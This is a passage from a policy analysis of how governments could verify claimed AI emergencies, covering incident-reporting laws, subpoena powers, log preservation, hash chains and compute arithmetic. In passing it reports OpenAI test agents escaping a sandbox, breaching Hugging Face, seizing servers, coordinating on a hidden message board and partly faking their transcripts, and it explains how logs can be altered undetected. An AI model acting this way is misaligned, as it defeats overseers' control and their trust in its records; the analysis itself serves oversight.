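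Beaumont and Easterly asked for evidence about different claims. The indicators of compromise Beaumont wanted would help a victim confirm that the event happened, and perhaps who was behind it, but an address in a log doesn't show whether a model or a script sent the request. Easterly's questions concern the AI's share of the work. Answering them, and checking Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90%, would require the transcripts.

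Several academics doubted that figure. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor who saw "a hybrid model" of AI working under human direction. Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by the news that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. But Anthropic was also admitting that its product had helped spies break into companies and government agencies, which it seems unlikely to have invented. Claude's involvement seems well supported, but we have only the company's word for how much it did on its own.

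Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It needed no legal powers to do this. The danger may have continued after the bans, because the company saw evidence that the hackers had passed their access to other teams. Those teams could stay inside a victim's network without using Claude, so an order to switch off the model would not have removed them.

### The November 2026 outages

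Between November 11 and 17, 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the NSA. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). Mullin credited the idea to a technology expert and explained that when AI repairs one piece of code, the change can ripple through older systems (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). He was describing an accident, but nobody could have checked the claim in that form because he does not seem to have named a model or said which outage it had caused.

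More specific claims proved easier to check. Flights stopped across the country for over four hours on November 13, and that evening the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ruled out its new AI system, SMART, as the cause (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Officials took longer to find the actual cause. The transportation secretary blamed a faulty router the next day (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*), although CNBC reported that officials had still not established a definitive cause that afternoon. By November 18 they had traced the failure to cable work at a site in Arkansas, which flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). The FAA therefore ruled out SMART several days before it could explain the failure, but it was clearing its own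 equipment, so a verifier would have wanted to see the records.

On November 18, the FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau's cyber teams had worked on the outages "from day one" and had no indication of malicious activity (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said the outages were separate and stemmed from maintenance and technical changes (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

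Those answers dealt with sabotage, which was not what Mullin had suggested. If a coding agent had written a faulty update, an FBI search for hackers would have found nothing. Microsoft, however, said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, for the Associated Press. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update. Neither explanation rules out that an AI wrote the code, though there is no evidence that one did.

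AI is indirectly connected to one of the outages. Clayton said the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and AI had helped to find those flaws. This connection is too remote to count as an AI system taking part, but a politician could truthfully say that the outage would not have happened without AI. A verifier should therefore insist on knowing what the AI system allegedly did.

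Public suspicion was a poor guide to any of this. Sabin (2026) reported in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that suspected bots of unknown origin drove nearly a third of the conspiratorial talk about the outages.

### A hypothetical theft with one AI step

Suppose thieves spent months preparing to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. During that time, they ran sham job interviews to reach its staff and hijacked one of its AI tools.

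If people carried out all the other steps, an announcement that the thieves had used AI would be true but badly misleading. Tighter control of that tool might have blocked one step, but emergency powers over AI developers would not have affected the fake interviews.

The table applies the six propositions to all three cases.

| Proposition | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Outages, November 2026 | Hypothetical exchange theft |
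|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Probably, but Anthropic published little that outsiders could check | Yes, as separate failures; officials found no link between them | Yes |
| An AI system took part | Yes; experts dispute how much it did | No evidence of it; Microsoft and the FAA issued specific denials | Yes, in one step among many |
| It was this model | Claude, according to Anthropic's records | Mullin's claim identified no model | The tool was the exchange's own; which model it ran is a separate question |
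| No person directed it | False: people chose targets and approved key steps | Does not arise unless an AI system took part | False: people prepared the theft for months |
| The danger continues | Possibly: other teams may have kept access after the bans | The outages ended, though hurried patching could cause more | Depends on whether the thieves kept any access |
| Ordinary powers cannot contain it | False for the accounts, which Anthropic closed itself; unclear for access the hackers passed on | False: engineers restored service | Not shown; powers over AI would not reach the human steps |

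## Legal powers to compel fast access

Most of the evidence for the six propositions is on the developer's computers, and a developer that disputes a claim has little reason to hand it over. A verifier would need four legal powers:

- to be told that something has happened, through incident reporting;
- to freeze the evidence, so that nobody deletes logs or retrains the model before investigators arrive;
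- to obtain the evidence, through inspections, interviews and subpoenas (binding demands for documents or testimony);
- to run the model, or to have somebody run it under supervision.

Legislators have concentrated on reporting, but preserving evidence is arguably more urgent in a claimed emergency. In the billing example, the electricity supplier has already raised the alarm, so a late report from the AI company would do limited damage, but nobody can recover a transcript that the company has erased.

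### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to granting all four powers. It applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign the code promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission would not say when OpenAI reported the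 hijacking of the German wiki, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met any of these deadlines.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check that a provider is complying. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by alerting the AI Office when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

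The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A provider that withholds information or access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are strong but not designed for fast use. The Commission chooses the deadline for each request, and the AI Office must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model. The articles on general-purpose models contain no express power to freeze logs after an incident. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

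Article 73 has firmer deadlines but applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure or screen job applicants. Their providers must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, or within ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until they have reported it, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, which is a limited version of a freeze. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then. They also expect AI agents to blur the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office, which could delay any intervention.

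### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires AI developers to report incidents but gives the state no power to compel access. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

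KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. The first is that nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The second is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is less certain, because the exclusion belongs to the part of the definition about models that deceive their developers and covers tests designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena's view that the law was unclear on this point therefore seems safer than stating flatly that the breach was exempt. KQED also reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement anyway.

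New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends the reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so a faster deadline would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

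Neither law lets the state freeze the developer's logs or test its model. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found that American state AI laws more generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not grant powers to intervene. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed from the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specifies what evidence people must preserve when they stop one.

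### Bills in Congress

Congress has a broader definition before it in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with support from both parties. Any one of four events would count as a critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The bill defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
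3. The developer loses control of the model.
4. The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under the same conditions as in the state laws.

Only the second event in the bill requires actual harm. California's law counts stolen weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury, so the bill would cover many more near misses.

The developer would have 72 hours to report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, starting when it had enough information to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If lives were at imminent risk, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The penalty for failing to report would be up to $1 million a day. But the report would have to include little more than the date, why the event qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The under secretary could ask for more by regulation.

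After an incident, the under secretary could also order an assessment by a licensed private verification organization. The assessors would get "timely access" to unredacted records, staff and systems, which might include running the model. This power covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Before any assessment could begin, the Commerce Department would have to write licensing rules, for which the bill allows 180 days, and license at least one organization. The FRONTIER Act doesn't give the under secretary power to issue subpoenas or freeze evidence. It would also override the incident-reporting laws of California and New York.

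A rival House bill, Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would by contrast require developers to preserve model weights and telemetry (automatically recorded data about a system's activity), according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. The bill sets a 15-day reporting deadline. It generally covers only incidents outside structured testing, so the breach that gave it momentum might not qualify.

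The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would grant none of the four powers. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding AI agents on a network, verifying who built and operates them, and cutting off their access, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. They would be voluntary for most organizations, though federal contractors would face pressure to comply. The standards could still help a verifier a good deal. In the billing example, an electricity supplier with an inventory of agents and a tamper-proof log would depend less on the AI company's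 records.

None of these bills appears to have become law. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs on September 9. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of that act, had pushed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse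 and have to be reintroduced.

### Subpoenas under existing law

State attorneys general already have subpoena power under consumer protection law, and the Hugging Face breach shows how fast they act. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. The states took their first joint step on August 3, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026), when fifteen state attorneys general (2026) asked the company to preserve all relevant records. Their letter was a request, not an order, but they warned that OpenAI could face sanctions if it lost records and litigation followed, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

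On August 20, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General sent OpenAI a binding demand, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), with a deadline of September 14, 55 days after OpenAI's admission. The subpoena is much broader than the seven questions in METR's agreement. It covers any unauthorized access by OpenAI's agents in July, including the takeover of the company's own computers on July 19, and requires records of similar incidents at other times. It also forbids OpenAI to destroy relevant documents and requires a sworn statement that nobody has concealed or falsified any. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why.

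Alabama's lawyers, however, wrote the subpoena for office paperwork and did not ask to run the model. They want most documents as single-page images, with no more than 1,000 to a folder, on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive. A transcript of several million tokens would fill thousands of such pages. Databases can stay in their original form, so the two sides could probably agree on a more sensible format, but that would also take time.

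Congress has been no faster. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senator Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. The deadline was 72 days after the company's admission. LaCasse also reports that House Democrats were preparing to set up a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they regained control of the chamber. Such a committee could demand records from an uncooperative company, but politicians would run it, and some of them might be seeking the powers in dispute.

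### The accident investigator as a template

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to model an AI investigator on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, and determines their probable causes (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*), but it does not punish anyone.

Federal law gives the NTSB close equivalents of all four powers. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately of an accident. They must preserve the wreckage and all related records until the NTSB takes custody. They may disturb the wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public. Investigators who show their credentials can enter the accident site and inspect related records and facilities. The board can subpoena witnesses and evidence and decide how to test an aircraft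 or its parts, often with help from the manufacturer's staff. A person who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison.

The exception for protecting the public would be useful in an AI case. A developer that suspects its model has gone rogue should be able to shut it down at once, as OpenAI did. The law would only have to add a requirement to keep an unaltered copy that investigators could run later.

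The table compares the NTSB's powers with those in the laws and the bill that would give a public body access to information about AI incidents.

| Law | Being told | Freezing evidence | Obtaining evidence | Running the model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | AI Office, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No express power | Yes, by a deadline the Commission sets | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
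| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | No | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department, 72 hours | No | Largest developers only, through a private verifier | Possibly, through the same verifier | $1 million per violation per day |
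| NTSB law (aviation) | NTSB, immediately | Yes | Yes | Yes, by testing the aircraft | 10 years in prison for concealing aircraft parts |

In the article that Common Dreams quotes, Arnold and Llerena attach safeguards to their proposal. They want investigations to open only when clear triggers are met and to cover only the incident. They would protect some confidential information by statute and let one agency take priority so that a company does not face duplicate inquiries.

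A verifier of claimed emergencies would need a different trigger from an accident investigator's. Most of the reporting rules described above rely on a developer to decide that it has something to report. The EU's scientific panel can also send an alert, and the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents, but neither would oblige anyone to investigate. A government's request for exceptional powers because of an AI event should be enough to open an investigation, even if no company has reported anything. Otherwise an invented event, which no company would report, might never be investigated.

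Limiting investigators to the incident is fair to developers, but someone has to decide when the incident began. OpenAI chose June 26 as the starting date for the outside investigation, although its agents had been leaving each other notes since May. A statute could let investigators follow evidence to earlier dates if they record their reasons.

The rule for deciding which agency leads an investigation also needs changing. The NTSB has priority over other federal investigators, but it must give way to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime. For AI incidents, this rule would let a government remove the independent investigator by alleging an attack. A better rule would let the FBI lead the criminal case while the verifier kept its own access to the evidence.

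The NTSB can disclose trade secrets only in limited circumstances. It cannot release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. A verifier could treat agents' written reasoning similarly. OpenAI objected to publishing much of this reasoning, but investigators had to read it to understand the attack.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose the supplier in the billing example makes its announcement on a Monday morning, and the government plans to decide about the data centers on Thursday. The AI company has said only that a test went slightly wrong.

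By Thursday, California would probably have received nothing. New York's deadline might have passed, but only if the company thought the deletion of 200,000 accounts met the state's definition. In Europe, a company that had signed the code might have filed a first report if it believed its model had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department might have the date of the incident and a paragraph about why it qualified. The recipient of a subpoena on Alabama's schedule would still have more than three weeks to respond.

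A reporting deadline also runs from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when the harm occurs. On June 27, OpenAI's staff learned that agents were using an internal server as a message board. If that counted as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the bill does not define loss of control, and staff on call thought the test could continue, so they would presumably not have filed a report. On a narrower reading, the reporting period would have started on July 20, when staff found the Hugging Face credentials, and the report would have been due two days after OpenAI's public announcement.

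Governments can stop an AI model much faster than they can investigate one. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, it disclosed no specific national security finding. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The FRONTIER Act would preserve some of this imbalance by letting the secretary of commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, before anyone had prepared a technical assessment.

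To be useful by Thursday, a verifier would need something like the following schedule:

- **Monday:** it orders the developer, the supplier and any cloud company involved to preserve their records and a runnable copy of the model.
- **Tuesday:** the developer hands over a first account, and investigators begin searching its systems themselves.
- **Wednesday:** they question the staff who ran the test and, if it is safe, rerun the model on the developer's own machines.
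- **Thursday:** they publish a provisional finding on the propositions they have been able to test.

The work inside OpenAI suggests that legal powers would help with only part of this. If Wijk and colleagues had had a right to search the company's systems, they could have started with the text search that produced their final set of transcripts, and perhaps saved two weeks. They would still have had to read the results, which took days even with AI assistance. A legal order also cannot recover records that no longer exist, such as the message board OpenAI lost when it replaced the server on July 6.

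### Court challenges

A developer that receives an American subpoena can usually refuse until a judge orders it to comply. Courts generally enforce an agency's demand if it is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry, but a few rounds of argument would use up the 72 hours.

Congress could not simply abolish independent review of demands for access. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished hotel owners for refusing to show guest records to the police on the spot, because it gave them no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. A law that fined AI developers for not opening their systems immediately could fail for the same reason. A duty judge who could hear objections within 24 hours would be a better solution.

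Evidence can be preserved sooner, because keeping a file does not reveal its contents. Federal law already lets the government require a communications provider to keep specified records, such as emails, for 90 days, renewable once, without first going to court. It is doubtful that this law covers a developer's internal test logs, but Congress could create a similar procedure for them.

In interviews, employees of American companies can invoke the right against self-incrimination, which the companies themselves do not have. The angry engineer who told the agents to delete the accounts could therefore refuse to answer questions, and investigators would have to find the instruction in the transcripts.

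European companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. A challenge does not suspend a decision unless the court orders it, so the investigation can normally continue in the meantime.

### Data abroad and open weights

The Office of the Alabama Attorney General demanded every document under OpenAI's control regardless of where the company stored it. Such a demand works against a company with staff and assets in the country, because a court can fine it, but works much less well against a foreign developer with neither. A Chinese developer might have to break its own country's law to comply with an American order, because China's Data Security Law forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Formal requests for legal help between governments commonly take months.

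In an urgent case, the verifier would do better to look for copies of the evidence in its own country. The victim has logs, and the attack may have passed through a domestic cloud provider or network. If those records are not enough, the verifier can report that the foreign developer refused access, but it should not treat the refusal as proof of guilt, because the developer may be obeying its own country's secrecy law.

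When a model's weights are freely downloadable, the verifier can test the original model without any legal power, but the developer has no records to hand over. The person who ran the model has the transcripts and may be anonymous, so the verifier would need authority to demand records from whoever rented out the chips. That authority would not help if the person used their own hardware. Perez proposes a similar emergency power for stopping agents, which would apply to the infrastructure they run on.

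An emergency order against the developer would not help much either. Under the FRONTIER Act, such an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not cover a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier.

### Does compulsion discourage candor?

Some people object that companies will say less if the law forces them to talk. Engineers who expect a subpoena may stop writing down their doubts, and lawyers may answer each question as narrowly as they can. OpenAI's arrangement with METR offers some support for this worry, because OpenAI invited investigators back twice, which a defendant seems very unlikely to do.

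The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to examine major hacking incidents, had no subpoena power. Microsoft still cooperated with its inquiry into a Chinese intrusion, and in 2024 the board published a report that severely criticized the company's security. But Microsoft was also a victim of that attack, and a developer accused of causing an emergency may be less forthcoming. The department that ran the board asked Congress for subpoena power.

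Aviation deals with the problem by separating fact-finding from punishment. Lawyers cannot use the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. These protections give people a reason to be honest with investigators, who could compel them to cooperate anyway. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports, and adding an independent investigation agency.

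Even if the verifier's report were protected, developers would still have reasons to be cautious. Prosecutors and state attorneys general could demand the same transcripts for their own cases, and a developer facing fifteen of them would follow its lawyers' advice about what to share. Still, compulsion matters most when a company does not want to talk, because voluntary arrangements can do little then.

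The objection is strongest for records that companies do not have to create. A developer could stop saving its agents' written reasoning out of fear of investigators, who could then not obtain it by subpoena. The law would need to specify which records developers must keep before any incident occurs, and for how long.

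## Logs, transcripts and compute records as evidence

A verifier with the legal power to see a developer's records still has to copy them before they disappear, and then check whether they are complete and accurate. In the billing example, some of the evidence was probably gone within seconds of the deletion.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's memory and ending with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI in a process model that covers collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. The table follows their order.

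| Evidence | When it disappears |
|---|---|
| Memory of the AI chips, with the model's calculations in progress | During a request or soon after it |
| Context window: all the text the model was reading, including its instructions | With the request, unless someone logged it |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Immediately, unless someone was capturing them |
| Memory of the server that runs the agent | When the server restarts |
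| Logs of requests and responses | When the developer's retention period ends |
| Document stores that the agent consulted | Gradually, as people add and remove documents |
| Transcripts, tool logs and the agent's saved notes | When the developer deletes them |
| Model weights | Rarely, but outsiders seldom have a copy |
| Training data and records of the training | Last, but the developer usually has the only copy |

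Their order leaves out network logs, job schedules and cloud bills. Network logs probably last about as long as request logs, and detailed records of which chips ran what probably last about as long as transcripts. Bills should outlast nearly everything, because companies have to keep their accounts for years.

An order to preserve records comes too late for anything that was in transit or in a chip's memory, unless the developer was already recording it. The contents of the server's memory survive only if nobody restarts the machine, and restarting it may be the first thing a worried engineer does. The request logs and everything below them in the table last until a person or scheduled software deletes them.

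That schedule can be short. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage. Under a 30-day rule, logs from the last day of the Hugging Face attack would have disappeared on August 12, eight days before Alabama issued its subpoena. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record times and model versions in their logs, and to keep them longer when agents do riskier work. Hacking tests should surely count as riskier work.

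Repairs can also destroy evidence. After agents took over some of OpenAI's computers, the company wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage. This was sensible security practice, but it would have erased any traces that nobody had copied. A verifier should therefore tell the developer at the start to copy each machine before cleaning it.

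Investigators should also look for surviving copies themselves. OpenAI told the outside investigators that replacing its server on July 6 had erased the agents' earlier message board. Yet OpenAI's technical report says the company preserved the server's storage when it took the server offline on July 5. Both statements could be true if the preserved storage didn't include the message board, but a verifier with a right to search would have checked whether it did.

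### Hashes, timestamps and outside copies

Investigators compute a file's hash, a short string of characters derived from its contents, so they can show later that nobody has changed the file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the verifier records the hash of a transcript, anyone can compute it again a year later and check whether the file is still the same.

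A log that keeps growing needs a chain of hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one. Changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain at that point, and a program can find the first break by recomputing the chain from the beginning. But a person who controls the whole log can alter an old entry and recompute every later hash, leaving no break. To detect this, investigators need a hash that the developer gave to somebody else before the alteration.

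The hash can be sent to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The signature is evidence that the log existed in that form by that time. The hash can also be sent to an append-only log outside the developer's control, where people can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Public logs of this kind already exist for the certificates that identify secure websites. An append-only log that the operator runs itself is much weaker, because outsiders still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

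A developer could deposit a hash of its logs every hour without revealing their contents. It would then have at most an hour to rewrite an entry without leaving evidence.

Reliable timestamps would also save investigators work. OpenAI's transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate those times from moments when an agent happened to look up the date. They think most of their estimates are close, but some could be wrong by hours.

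The verifier should also hash the model's weights so that it can later prove which model it tested. The hash does not prove that the same model did the damage. To prove that, the developer would have had to record the model's exact version, settings and available documents at the time of each action. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call such a record "model version attestation" and list it among the tools that investigators still lack.

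### Why an intact record can be false

A hash can show that a record has not changed since somebody computed the hash, but it cannot show that the record was true to begin with. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and records each run. They gave the harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check.

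Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modifications. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records looked complete but left out some of the model's tool calls. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Better logging products may not prevent omissions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

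Agents have falsified records as well. Hashing the OpenAI transcripts that agents had partly faked would have preserved the fakes perfectly.

Careful reading is not enough to find altered records reliably. When Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place, two AI models detected about half of the alterations. A third model detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37%.

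Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures and hash chains cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once and its operator leaves that action out of the log. The log, including its signatures, is then identical to the one the operator would have written if the agent had done everything else the same but never broken the rule. An auditor who has only the log will reach the same conclusion in both cases, so an auditor who correctly concludes that every action followed the rules in one case will wrongly conclude it in the other. To support a claim about everything an agent did, the auditor needs evidence from another source that would be different if the agent had taken the omitted action.

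Dai and colleagues created such evidence by placing a separate logger at two points a harness cannot avoid, its exchanges with the model and its actions on the computer. Comparing the two accounts exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The method depends on whoever runs the logger being honest. To check this, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 exchanges from those runs, and every copy matched the logger's record.

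This last check would not work for a developer testing its own model, because the developer is both the operator and the provider. Someone outside the company would have to run a logger that the agents could not tamper with. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the server that carried much of their traffic, so a logger on that server would not have been independent of them.

### Testing for missing records by sampling

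A verifier can estimate how much is missing from a set of records if it has an independent list of events. Financial auditors do something similar when they get confirmations from outside parties and look for each transaction in the company's books. In the billing example, the electricity supplier's server log lists the commands the intruder sent. The verifier can pick 100 of them at random and look for each one in the transcripts the AI company supplied.

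Suppose the verifier draws 100 of the listed commands at random and finds all of them in the transcripts. If a share m of the listed commands were missing from the transcripts, the chance of finding all 100 would be (1 − m)^100. That chance is below 5% when m exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. The verifier can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3% of the listed commands are missing.

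If all n items in a sample are found, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 items, 1% for 300 and 0.3% for 1,000. Each missing item raises the bound. In their final check, Wijk and colleagues could not find the author of one of the 100 messages, which gives an upper bound of 4.7%.

Even a small missing share can include the most important entry. If the supplier's log lists 100,000 commands, 3% is 3,000 commands. The log would not include the angry engineer's instruction, because the engineer gave it to the agents and the supplier never received it. Investigators would have to start from the test system's login records instead.

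The calculation fails if the developer chose what could be sampled. Suppose the agents sent 10,000 commands and the developer deleted 2,000 embarrassing ones from its transcripts. A verifier that samples commands from the supplier's list will find that about one in five is missing from the transcripts. But if it samples from a list the developer compiled without those 2,000 commands, every item will match. The formula will then give an upper bound of 3% when the true figure is 20%, and a larger sample will lower that bound further without correcting the error.

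The outside investigation of OpenAI had a mild form of this weakness, because its samples came from the company's own copy of the message board. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed anything from that copy, but this test could not have detected a message missing from both the copy and the transcripts.

The company should also hand over its transcripts, or at least their hashes, before the verifier draws the sample. Otherwise the company could see which 100 commands the verifier had picked and supply transcripts for only those.

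### What compute records can refute

Compute records show little about what an agent was doing, but they can rule out some claims about scale. Suppose a minister announces that 1,000 copies of a rogue model are running in one data center. The model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A single copy therefore needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and 1,000 separate copies need about 13,000. If the building has 2,000 such chips, it has room for only about 150 copies, so the minister's claim is false as stated.

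A weaker form of the claim might still be true. Engineers can compress a model, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, seven chips can hold a copy, and the building has room for 285 copies. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer can hold a copy. Engineers can also keep part of a model in ordinary memory, though the model will then respond much more slowly. But a working model needs memory for the text it is processing as well as for its weights, so the true requirement is somewhat above these minimums.

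The biggest caveat is that one copy of a model can serve many agents at once, because the same chips can process many conversations in parallel. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board did not need 1,200 copies of their models. Showing that a data center has no room for 1,000 copies therefore does not refute a claim that it is running 1,000 agents. The verifier should ask the minister whether the claim is about copies or agents.

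Similar arithmetic helps test a claim that a model has copied itself to another site. Sending 1,000 GB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and a complete network log should show a transfer of that size. If only 5 GB left the building on the night of the claimed copy, the full weights did not leave over the network that night. Somebody could still have sent them in small pieces over several weeks or carried them out on a drive.

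Job records can also contradict a developer's denial. If the AI company says its test ended at midnight, but the schedule shows the job occupying 300 chips until five in the morning, the company needs to explain the extra five hours. But the company's own staff labeled those jobs, and a chip running an attack can look much like a chip running a permitted test. If the company rents its chips, the cloud firm's bill separately records the hours, though normally not what the chips were doing.

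### Records that other parties hold

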